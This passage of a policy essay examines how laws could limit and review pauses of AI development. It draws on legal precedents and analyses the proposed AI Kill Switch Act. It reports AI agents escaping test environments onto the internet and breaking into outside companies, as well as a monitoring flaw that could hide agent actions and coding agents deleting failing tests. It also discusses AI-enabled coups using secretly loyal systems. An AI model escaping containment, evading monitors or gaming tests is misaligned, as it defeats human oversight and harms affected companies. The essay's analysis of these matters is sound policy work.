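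Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared a Covid-19 emergency under both the 1945 and 1976 laws on 10 March 2020. She issued a new declaration on 1 April and asked the legislature for 70 more days, but it extended the emergency only to 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 law and immediately declared another under the same law for the same pandemic. She also announced that the emergency under the 1945 law was still in force.

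Several healthcare providers sued because Whitmer had barred them from performing nonessential procedures, and a federal court asked the Michigan Supreme Court to interpret the two laws. In *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), decided on 2 October, all seven justices held that Whitmer had no authority under the 1976 law after 30 April. The lead opinion concluded that she could declare the same emergency only once, even though the law says that the governor "shall" declare a disaster when she finds one and the pandemic had plainly not ended. Foley & Lardner's *Michigan Supreme Court Sets Limits on Emergency Powers of Governor* summarizes the reasoning, which was that declaring the emergency again every 28 days had effectively nullified the need for legislative approval.

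The justices struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three. The majority objected that it gave the governor broad powers for an unlimited time and required only that her orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied that these standards were as precise as the subject allowed. Whitmer asked the court to delay the ruling's effect until 30 October, but it refused on 12 October, according to ICLE's *Navigate Your Practice Through COVID-19*.

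It is hard to call Whitmer's emergency a pretext, because the virus was killing people in Michigan and three justices thought the 1945 law gave her all the authority she needed. But a time limit has to bind honest officials too, and this one did not bind her for 155 days. Chichester, Giffen and colleagues report in *In Fractured Opinion, Michigan Supreme Court Strikes Down Governor’s Emergency Authority* that she issued more than 100 orders under the 1945 law during that time. Three days after the ruling, the state's health director imposed new rules on masks and gatherings under a separate public health law.

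A restart rule in a single AI statute would be just as easy to avoid unless it covered every power that can produce the same pause, including export controls.

### Deepwater drilling, 2010

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. In late May the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore, which owns vessels that serve deepwater rigs, sued. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium because the department had not adequately explained or justified it. The department had claimed that seven engineering experts reviewed the policy, but five of them had never recommended a moratorium, according to Courthouse News.

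Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the same day that he would issue a new order. On 12 July he replaced the first moratorium with a second, which selected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth but stopped nearly the same ones. It was due to end on 30 November, about when the first would have expired. The law blog 600 Camp's *Contempt finding reversed against Interior Dep't about drilling moratorium* (2012) notes that the new order rested on more detailed findings. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) is sympathetic to the government but still describes the new order as "nearly identical in its terms".

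Feldman held the department in contempt of court. He wrote that each step it took after his injunction "showcases its defiance", and he ordered it to pay $530,000 toward the other side's legal costs. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him by two votes to one in November 2012 and issued a revised opinion the following April. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), the court agreed that the department immediately tried to avoid the effect of the injunction, but found that it did not violate the injunction's terms. Feldman had barred the department from enforcing the first moratorium, but he had not clearly said that drilling should resume until he ruled again. In her dissent, Elrod (2013) objected that the majority gave too little weight to the circumstances as a whole.

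The second moratorium has a good defense. Feldman had faulted the department's reasons, and the normal remedy for a badly reasoned order is a better-reasoned one. If agencies could not try again, one drafting mistake could leave a real danger unchecked, and oil was still flowing from the well on 12 July. But Salazar announced the decision before his department had written its new findings, so it probably wrote them to justify what he had decided. The department seems to have been honest about the danger but evasive toward the court.

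Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, so the drilling companies' victory in June had gained them 20 days at most. The contempt dispute lasted another two and a half years and ended with no penalty. Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013) treats the case as an example of how hard it is for private parties to hold the government to an injunction. A judge who lifts an AI pause could prevent much of this by barring the agency from issuing a substantially similar order without new evidence or the court's permission.

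### OpenAI, August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses had no legal limit, since the company imposed them on itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI used the pause to tighten security and expand its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. It held its largest planned run longer, to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and let it go ahead on 28 August.

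On 20 September, 23 days later, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause on 25 September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reported that the pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. It was to last until OpenAI had both confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company also expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

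OpenAI restarted the pause in good faith. It had learned that a safeguard it relied on did not work, and the pause delayed its own products. The escape also casts some doubt on the decision to resume work in August, though a company can inspect its systems carefully and still miss a fault.

The second pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which seems to begin when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause lasted six days, counted from the public announcement.

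During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training. By its own account, it met both of its conditions. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The public therefore could not question the decision for 22 days.

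No outside evaluator appears to have had a say in ending the pause. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before the second pause began. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published a summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

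Outsiders got longer access only after training had resumed. On 16 November, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that day, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board review the company's own safety decisions.

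A company loses money every day it is paused, so it is more likely to resume too early than to pause again without cause. Outside evaluators would be most useful when a company decides to resume. A law that makes it harder to restart a pause should apply only to pauses the government imposes, because nobody gains if OpenAI needs permission to stop its own training.

### Rules for restarting

Here is how four possible rules might have worked in these cases, if they had applied.

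| Rule | Michigan, April 2020 | Drilling, July 2010 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence for each restart | Probably allows it, since the pandemic produced new figures daily | Allows it if better findings count as new evidence | Allows it |
| Approval by a second body | Blocks it, since the legislature had declined | Depends on the body | Delays it for little benefit |
| Cap on total days | Blocks it once the governor has used up her days | Allows a six-month total, since the end date barely moved | Allows it |
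| Prompt review by a body that did not order the first pause | Might have ended it in May | Tests the new findings early | Checks a decision that hurt only OpenAI |

The Cato Institute's demand for fresh evidence at each renewal should extend to restarts, or a governor could avoid it by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one. But a continuing danger keeps producing new evidence, and an AI agency can get more by running another test. The evidence should have to show that the danger is different from, or worse than, what people believed when the first pause ended, so another failed test of a kind they already knew about would not be enough.

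Requiring more approvals to restart a pause matters most when pauses are very short. If any one of three key-holders can stop a model for a day, a key-holder with a grudge could do it every day. A second key-holder should therefore have to approve restarting a pause on old evidence. Requiring all three would be too strict, because that rule missed nearly half of the real dangers in the earlier example.

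With a cap, nobody needs to judge the director's motives. A limit of 28 days in any 180 would let her keep a model offline on her own authority for at most about 16 percent of the time. The drafters have to decide whether the cap applies to each model or to each company. If it applies to each model, she can pause Lark 3.1 when she runs out of days for Lark 3. If it applies to each company, Larkfield could wait until she has used all her days and then release something dangerous. Either problem is tolerable if a second body can approve pauses beyond the cap.

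Whoever reviews a restart should have had no part in ordering or lifting the first pause. An official who ordered it may want to prove she was right, and one who lifted it may not want to admit she was wrong. The review also has to be quicker than Michigan's, which took five months.

These rules can be combined. The director could restart a pause on her own for a few days if she had new evidence and had not reached her cap. Without new evidence, she would need a second body's approval first.

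### The fear of lifting

Each of these rules also gives the director a reason not to lift the first pause. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Lark 3 is still dangerous. Keeping it offline for another month would do its users 30 units of harm, and a dangerous Lark 3 would do 20 units of harm a day until she stopped it again. If a restart takes 2 days, the expected harm from lifting the pause is 0.1 × 20 × 2 = 4 units, so she should lift it. If a restart takes the 38 days of the ordinary procedure, the expected harm is 76 units, so she should keep the model offline. The two choices have the same expected harm if a restart takes 15 days.

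These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often officials prolong a pause for this reason. Officials may also be slow to lift a pause even when it is easy to restart. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX again at any time, but it took 20 months to clear the aircraft. Fear of blame may make the director hesitate to lift the pause, even if she could restart it in two days.

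A staged return makes it easier to lift the pause. Suppose a week with 200 monitored customers reduces the chance of danger from 10 to 2 percent. The expected loss from letting everyone back then falls to about 15 units, even if restarting the pause takes 38 days, so she should lift the pause.

The director could also write the restart into the order that lifts the pause. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly lifted United Nations sanctions but let any of several governments bring them back after about 30 days if Iran seriously broke its commitments, without a new vote that Russia or China could veto. Western governments would have been much less willing to lift the sanctions without this "snapback". Britain, France and Germany used it in September 2025, and Iran, Russia and China disputed its validity, so an automatic restart does not prevent arguments about whether the conditions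 for it have been met.

The order could specify that Lark 3 goes offline for seven days if an independent laboratory confirms that the model has used, even once, a password nobody gave it. Any longer pause would need the usual approval. Unlike Anthropic after the June order, Larkfield would know which behavior it had to prevent. The director could lift the pause knowing that she could stop the model again within hours.

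## Limits on those who hold the power during a pause

A government that orders a pause may be free to continue the work that everyone else has to stop. This exemption can turn a safety measure into a way for the government to get ahead, even if nobody planned it.

### A six-month pause with one exemption

Suppose Larkfield's best model is three months ahead of a secret government program. The government halts all private training for six months, on the grounds that the newest models are too dangerous to build, but continues its own. When the pause ends, the government is three months ahead.

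The government's program could gain more by using the chips that the pause has left idle. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might happen in the United States, where the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defense and control the distribution of the materials and services they require. A president who reserved enough computing power could in effect ban frontier training outside a government project without nationalizing any company. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. If the extra chips doubled the program's pace, it would make a year's progress in six months.

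| Who stops for six months | Larkfield's position afterward |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 months ahead |
| Private companies only | 3 months behind |
| Private companies only, while the government uses their chips | 9 months behind |

These numbers are invented, and a month of progress is a crude unit. But they show why the government might not want to end the pause, since each extra month adds one or two months to its lead.

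Exempting the government from the pause also casts doubt on whether there is an emergency. If training these models is dangerous, it is dangerous in a government building too. Officials could answer that their site is more secure, that foreign governments have not stopped, and that they need strong models to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. These are good reasons to let the state keep using the models it has, but weaker reasons to let it train better ones, because a secure building offers little protection against a model that its own developers cannot control.

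### Companies that would gain from a freeze

A company can benefit from a pause without ordering it. If the law stops all training, the leading company keeps its lead. If the law instead sets a ceiling at the level of today's best models, competitors can catch up and the leader loses its advantage. A leading company that lobbies for a halt to all training therefore deserves more suspicion than one that lobbies for a ceiling.

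A pause might put a start-up out of business even if a frontier company lost more money. The usual reply is that frontier laboratories would also lose money, since they have the most expensive chips and have promised their investors growth. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run fits this reply, because it delayed only Anthropic's own model and left its rivals free to train. But a company with a popular product can use its training chips to serve more customers during a pause, while a start-up that has not released anything still has to pay its staff.

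The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. The bootleggers' profits did not prove the Baptists wrong about drink. Similarly, a company's stake in a pause is a reason to check its evidence and keep it from drafting the rules, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

### AI-assisted seizures of power

The value of a nine-month lead depends on what the models can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. The paper describes three ways around them:

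- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use, such as military robots that pass every security test.
- A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup becomes possible.

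A pause that spares one program helps create exclusive access of this kind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier. An agency could also use a pause power to prevent a coup, by stopping a company whose chief was building secret loyalties into its models. The danger of coups is therefore a reason to pause everyone equally rather than to have no pause power.

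In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI removes the human limits on a president's power. A president has time for perhaps 30 major issues, and nearly three million federal employees can delay, misread or quietly resist what he wants. A model trained on his speeches and orders could check every memo against his preferences and supply an opinion on matters he had never considered. Rozenshtein also expects AI to make emergencies more common, because it gives attackers new capabilities. Emergency powers used to recede when wars ended, but the threat might now be permanent. In his example, a crisis passes within 48 hours and the government keeps the surveillance it set up in response.

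A reply in Lawfare agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but predicts that this would happen through a single model in the Oval Office, which would bring information up to the president instead of pushing his views down. If so, a pause that covered every department but exempted one secure White House system would leave the most important system running.

These arguments are forecasts. Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, and Rozenshtein's example of what has already happened is modest. He reports that the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to review and classify federal employees' replies to a mass email. He thinks today's tools are enough to do the rest of what he describes, but running the departments is a much larger task than sorting email. The power to pause AI doesn't give its holder an army, though an AI program exempt from the pause might eventually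 provide something like one.

### What an order may contain

Limits on whoever holds the power to pause AI are easiest to pass in the law that creates that power. As Rozenshtein notes, a president can veto later restrictions on himself, but he is less likely to veto a law that also gives him something he wants.

The simplest limit is a closed list of permitted measures, which makes any other measure unlawful even in a real emergency. The Cato Institute would leave out the most sweeping emergency tools, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated statutes. For Lark 3, the list might let the director take the model offline, halt its training, switch off a tool, preserve the logs and send in a testing team.

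A closed list fails when an emergency calls for something nobody foresaw, as happened with Compound's pause guardian. It can also fail because a company whose product is offline will offer concessions that nobody could order it to make. Anthropic's promises in June 2026, for instance, went well beyond fixing the flaw. A statute could require companies to publish every commitment they make during a pause, and could make commitments outside the list unenforceable. Neither rule would stop a director from later favoring companies that had been helpful.

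In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, by six votes to three, and he returned the mills at once. A ban on seizing AI models would be harder to enforce than that ruling was. Everyone could see who was running a steel mill, but an official could return a company's machines and secretly keep a copy of the model's weights.

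Officials may also have a good reason to enter a data center, for example if managers refuse to switch off a dangerous model or have lost control of it. The law could let them cut the power and seal the machines but forbid them to copy the model or run it. It should explicitly override older statutes. Otherwise the executive might use the Defense Production Act to get what the AI law forbids.

A ban on suspending unrelated laws leaves room for argument about which laws are related. A model that spreads through hospital computers, for example, could raise questions of privacy law, labor law and medical licensing. A legislature could avoid most of this argument by listing the few rules the director may suspend.

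Applying pause orders equally to state projects would deal directly with the exemption problem. An order that stopped private training above a certain size would stop the government's too. Secrecy is the most likely reason this rule would fail, because legislators cannot check whether a program has paused if they do not know it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes bodies that could do the checking. In her design for a government AGI project, Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the training of new models, and the project would have its own auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. She wants these bodies to make the project safer, but the board could also certify that the project had stopped when private companies did. Its members would need the data center's power records, since a large training run uses a lot of electricity. A remote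 off-switch in the chips would help only if somebody outside the program controlled it.

A government might abandon a total ban on exemptions after the first serious cyberattack. It seems better to let an independent body grant an exemption for a stated defensive use, and to let private companies resume training if the government trains a more capable model during the pause. This remedy is crude because it responds to one dangerous training run by allowing several others, but it removes the reward for cheating.

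### Published reasons and reports to legislators

When officials have to give reasons, courts can compare those reasons with the evidence and sometimes expose a pretext. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would include a question about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents that emerged in court showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. In 2019 five Supreme Court justices found that his stated reason seemed "contrived", and the government dropped the question.

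But the census case took more than a year, and the evidence behind an AI pause will often be classified. The director could write a short public statement and a full version for reviewers, and file both within hours of the order. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, not on reasons its lawyers think of later, and an AI statute should apply the same rule. If the director publicly cites only a serious security risk, this safeguard will depend entirely on the reviewers who read the full version.

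Reports to legislators do little good if the legislators can't discuss them. In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret surveillance program. Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the program because secrecy rules barred him from consulting staff or lawyers, and he kept a copy in a safe. The program continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later.

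Reports on an AI pause should therefore go to members of every party and to technical staff with security clearances. The governing party will not always want to embarrass its own executive, and the opposition may exaggerate, but each has a reason to notice what the other leaves out. Rozenshtein suggests restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress, and appointing an inspector general for AI. He concedes that the agencies may capture their inspector and legislators who understand AI may still defer to the president.

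### Court review and the tariff ruling

The best recent test of how courts handle emergency powers concerned tariffs. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" or "prohibit" imports, among other things, to deal with an unusual foreign threat. No president had used it to impose tariffs before.

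The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The relevant clause lists nine actions a president may take, such as investigating or blocking a transaction, and none of them involves raising revenue. The government argued that tariffs fall between compelling and prohibiting imports, both of which the law allows. The Court replied that tariffs differ from the listed powers in kind, not just in degree.

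An AI agency would be tempted to argue similarly that if it may switch Lark 3 off, it may also let the model run in return for a fee or a copy of the weights. The Court's reasoning suggests that a power to stop something does not automatically include a power to charge for letting it continue. That reasoning would help Larkfield much less against a simple order to stop, because "prohibit" is on the list.

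The case also shows why limits on scope are useful. The justices could rule on the tariffs by interpreting the statute, without deciding whether drugs or trade deficits were a real emergency. Judges who would hesitate to contradict a president about a danger can still rule that the statute does not authorize a measure. Three of the six justices in the majority also wrote that the usual requirement of clear authorization from Congress has no exception for emergency statutes. This broader principle is not binding, because the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case.

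The litigation failed as a prompt remedy, though. The challengers won in all three lower courts, but the tariffs remained in effect because the courts put their rulings on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled 324 days after Trump announced the worldwide tariffs. A six-month AI pause announced on the same day would have ended a month before the justices heard the case.

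Trump obeyed the ruling and then announced new tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the government's lawyers had earlier told a court had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he ended the tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba but left the related national emergency in place. Still, the challengers forced the president to use a narrower power. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, whereas the government had claimed that IEEPA had no such limits.

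An AI statute could speed up review by naming a court and giving it days to rule. Judges may reasonably keep a possibly dangerous model offline during an appeal, but then the appeal needs a deadline too. Even a ruling within days may come too late if the government itself uses AI. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that such a government could act before courts can intervene. Its victims would have to seek a remedy afterward, which is harder to obtain and may be worth little.

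### Staff who object and officials who lie

An unlawful order usually needs someone to carry it out. Soldiers and police in Seoul helped to end martial law by not trying very hard to carry out their orders. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to copy Lark 3's weights could stop an illegal seizure before any judge hears of it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff a dissent channel that has to resolve their concerns, not just record them. A representative would speak for objectors so that they could stay anonymous. She also suggests that whistleblower law protect anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, rather than only those who report a "substantial and specific danger". These protections are sensible, but an objector will be hard to keep anonymous in a secret program where only four people have seen the logs.

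The staff may also be AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that government employees can resist unlawful orders, partly because a later administration might prosecute them, and that insiders revealed scandals such as the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. AI agents that replace these employees will, by default, obey their superiors and keep their superiors' secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make such agents comply with court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. This might restore part of the check that human employees provide. But a system that decides for itself which orders are lawful is also harder to control, and loss of control is one of the dangers that pauses are meant to prevent.

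A legislature could also make it a crime to declare an AI emergency on evidence that the official knows to be false. Convictions would be rare, because prosecutors would have to prove what the official believed, and officials seeking a pretext more often exaggerate evidence than invent it. An American president would be especially hard to punish. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents full immunity for using their core constitutional powers, presumptive immunity for other official acts and none for private ones. *He's the Boss* (Anderson, 2025) describes the ruling too broadly, as giving presidents immunity for any crime they commit using their presidential powers.

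The president's immunity does not extend to subordinates, although the president can pardon them for federal crimes. The law could require the agency's chief scientist to sign the evidence for a pause and punish her if she deliberately omitted a test that weighed against pausing. A missing test is easier to prove than a bad motive, and the threat of prosecution would give her a good reason to refuse if the director asked her to omit a test.

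### Can law constrain emergency action at all?

None of these limits matters if officials ignore the law in an emergency. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought no law could bind them. In *Political Theology* (1922), he argued that nobody can specify in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or require. He also argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that whoever decides whether conditions are normal is the real sovereign. Schmitt later joined the Nazi party and defended Hitler's political murders, but this does not refute his argument.

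AI arguably strengthens Schmitt's point, since its worst dangers may be new. But his argument is stronger about when emergency powers should begin than about what they should allow. A legislature can leave the definition of danger fairly open and still forbid the director from copying the model, and a court can enforce that rule without deciding whether the danger was real.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept part of Schmitt's diagnosis in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) but are much less worried by it. Legislators and judges act late, know less than the executive and don't want to be blamed for a disaster, so they defer to the president whatever the statutes provide. Posner and Vermeule think elections and public opinion restrain presidents instead. A president who needs the public to trust him has reason to limit his own discretion, for example by appointing people from the other party.

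The Supreme Court has often deferred to presidents who claim emergency powers. Rozenshtein cites its approval of Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the internment of Japanese Americans and Trump's first-term travel bans, with the steel case among the exceptions. Speaking in October 2025, he mentioned the tariffs as a current use of emergency power, but the Court struck them down four months later.

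It is hard to tell why presidents comply with such rulings. Truman returned the mills and Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs, but Posner and Vermeule could argue that both men feared the political backlash from defying the Court. Voters would object largely because they expect presidents to obey judges, so law and politics are less separate than the theory suggests. Political pressure also offers little protection against an AI pause that covers one company's model, since few voters would notice it, so legal review may be the only restraint.

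In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross argues that when judges and legislators stretch the law to fit one crisis, the stretched version remains for the next. He would keep the law strict and accept that an official may sometimes have to break it. The official would have to admit openly what she had done, and the public would then decide whether to forgive or punish her.

Lincoln came close to this in 1861. He enlarged the army and spent money without authority from Congress, then told Congress that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. It largely did. Gross's approach would help with the gaps in a closed list. If stopping Lark 3 required something nobody had foreseen, the director could do it, say so and ask the legislature to protect her from punishment.

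However, officials seldom admit to breaking the law. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers wrote secret memos arguing that brutal interrogation methods were legal, so that nobody would have to admit it. The approach also favors reckless officials over cautious ones, and the threat of punishment does less to deter a president with immunity.

David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials who claim legal authority for their actions also take on a duty to justify them by legal standards. Where secrecy makes ordinary review difficult, he favors designing better institutions, such as tribunals where lawyers with security clearances represent people who cannot see the evidence against them. He also warns that review without substance can be worse than none because it makes unchecked power look lawful, as a panel overseeing an AI pause would if it approved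 every order it received.

Some of Dyzenhaus's best evidence comes from a British case. After the 2001 attacks, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the country's highest court held, by eight votes to one, that this violated human rights. The ruling could not free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. Suspected foreign terrorists also had few defenders among voters. Yet within three months Parliament replaced the detention power with control orders, which were milder but could still confine a suspect to his home for much of the day.

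The tariff ruling had much the same result. A few famous cases cannot establish how often legal limits work, but they suggest that in an emergency, the law may narrow what a government does more often than it stops the government. That would still be valuable in an AI pause, because a director who can only keep Lark 3 offline for a month is much less dangerous than one who can also take a copy of it.

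However, all of this evidence comes from governments staffed by people. Truman could not have kept the mills for long if his own officials had refused to defy the Court. A president whose orders went to obedient AI systems might not need his officials' cooperation.

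## What current law and pending bills provide

Congress has never passed a law written for stopping AI systems. The bill that comes closest is the fifteen-page *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers, and when

The bill covers a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or shares such a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use is exempt.

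These conditions leave some gaps. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a model released in June would be exempt until at least the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. Counting all of a company's large models together seems more natural, but the text is ambiguous. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model still in training, since nobody outside the company can use it yet and none of the bill's measures mentions training. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close these gaps, because the bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. The Secretary, who would hold the power, would therefore also decide its scope.

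Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Such an incident is also what permits the Secretary to issue an emergency order. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
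- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

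A trigger that requires ten deaths comes too late to prevent the first disaster. The trigger for unintended goals has the opposite fault, because it requires no harm at all. Coding agents are known for shortcuts such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and an agent that does this is pursuing a goal nobody intended. A Secretary who wanted an excuse to act against a company could probably find one in a week of customer complaints.

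However, none of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) In the Larkfield example, Lark 3 had misbehaved only in an evaluator's test runs, so the Secretary could do nothing until it misbehaved with a customer. The bill may not even cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into the company. The text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters can hardly have had the case in mind. They could fix this by adding a few words about systems that escape from a test.

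### The emergency order and its review

The Secretary, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, first determines that a covered incident "has occurred". Perez criticizes this wording because it allows a response to a completed incident but not to an imminent one. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. Requiring it would add little independence, because all three answer to the president.

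The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This limit is useful because a judge could apply it without deciding whether the danger was real. For example, shutting down a model for every customer because it deleted one test would plainly be disproportionate. But the limit accounts only for the incident, not for the harm that the stop would do to users. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capabilities, but the text doesn't repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

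The list of permitted measures is also open-ended, because an order "may include" the four shutdown capabilities but isn't limited to them. The Secretary might, for example, order a company to submit its next model for approval. The company could cite the Supreme Court's tariff ruling to argue that an unlisted measure must resemble the listed ones, but a closed list would have avoided the dispute.

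A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Perez points out that no other American proposal requires a company to preserve the weights, without which the model could not be restored. But the bill doesn't prohibit inspectors from copying the weights.

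The Secretary must also report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for the report, and it doesn't require the report to include the evidence or Congress to vote on anything.

Suppose Lark 3 misbehaves with a customer, and the Secretary orders it offline at eight on a Monday evening. Larkfield has until eight on Wednesday evening to ask for reconsideration, and the model stays offline meanwhile. The same Secretary then has five days to decide. If no decision comes by the following Monday, the request counts as refused.

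Reversing that default would let a dangerous model back online if an official missed a deadline. The default also gives the company a definite answer within a week. Although the default looks perverse, the real fault is that the person who issued the order also reviews it. Having someone else review the order would fix that better than changing the default.

Suppose Larkfield repairs Lark 3 on day 10. Larkfield's right to ask for reconsideration ended on day 2. It can still write to the Secretary, who has no duty to answer, and until day 60 it can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. But the judges would mostly consider whether the order was lawful when the Secretary issued it, and a later repair has little bearing on that. They would also have no deadline for ruling. The same court ruled on one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic more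 than six months after the Pentagon made it.

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The smallest company that the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the $20 million fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily income. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 percent of daily income, and the company might pay it rather than shut down. In that case, the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order. The company is entitled to a hearing before the Secretary fines it, but not before the Secretary takes its product offline.

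The bill sets no expiry date for orders, does not require a second body to ratify them and states no conditions for lifting them. Adding these three provisions would take perhaps a page. Any one omission might be tolerable if the bill contained the other two safeguards. An order with no end date is acceptable if the company knows what it has to repair and someone independent will check the repair, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. An order with no conditions does limited damage if it lapses after three weeks. But under this bill an order lasts until the Secretary or a court ends it, and the bill never requires the Secretary to review it.

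### The case for having a law at all

Rep. Ted Lieu argues for acting now in his office's *AI models are escaping their cages*, which calls the summer's incidents "warning shots". After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three outside companies since April. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Anthropic's models already had access because an outside vendor had left them connected.

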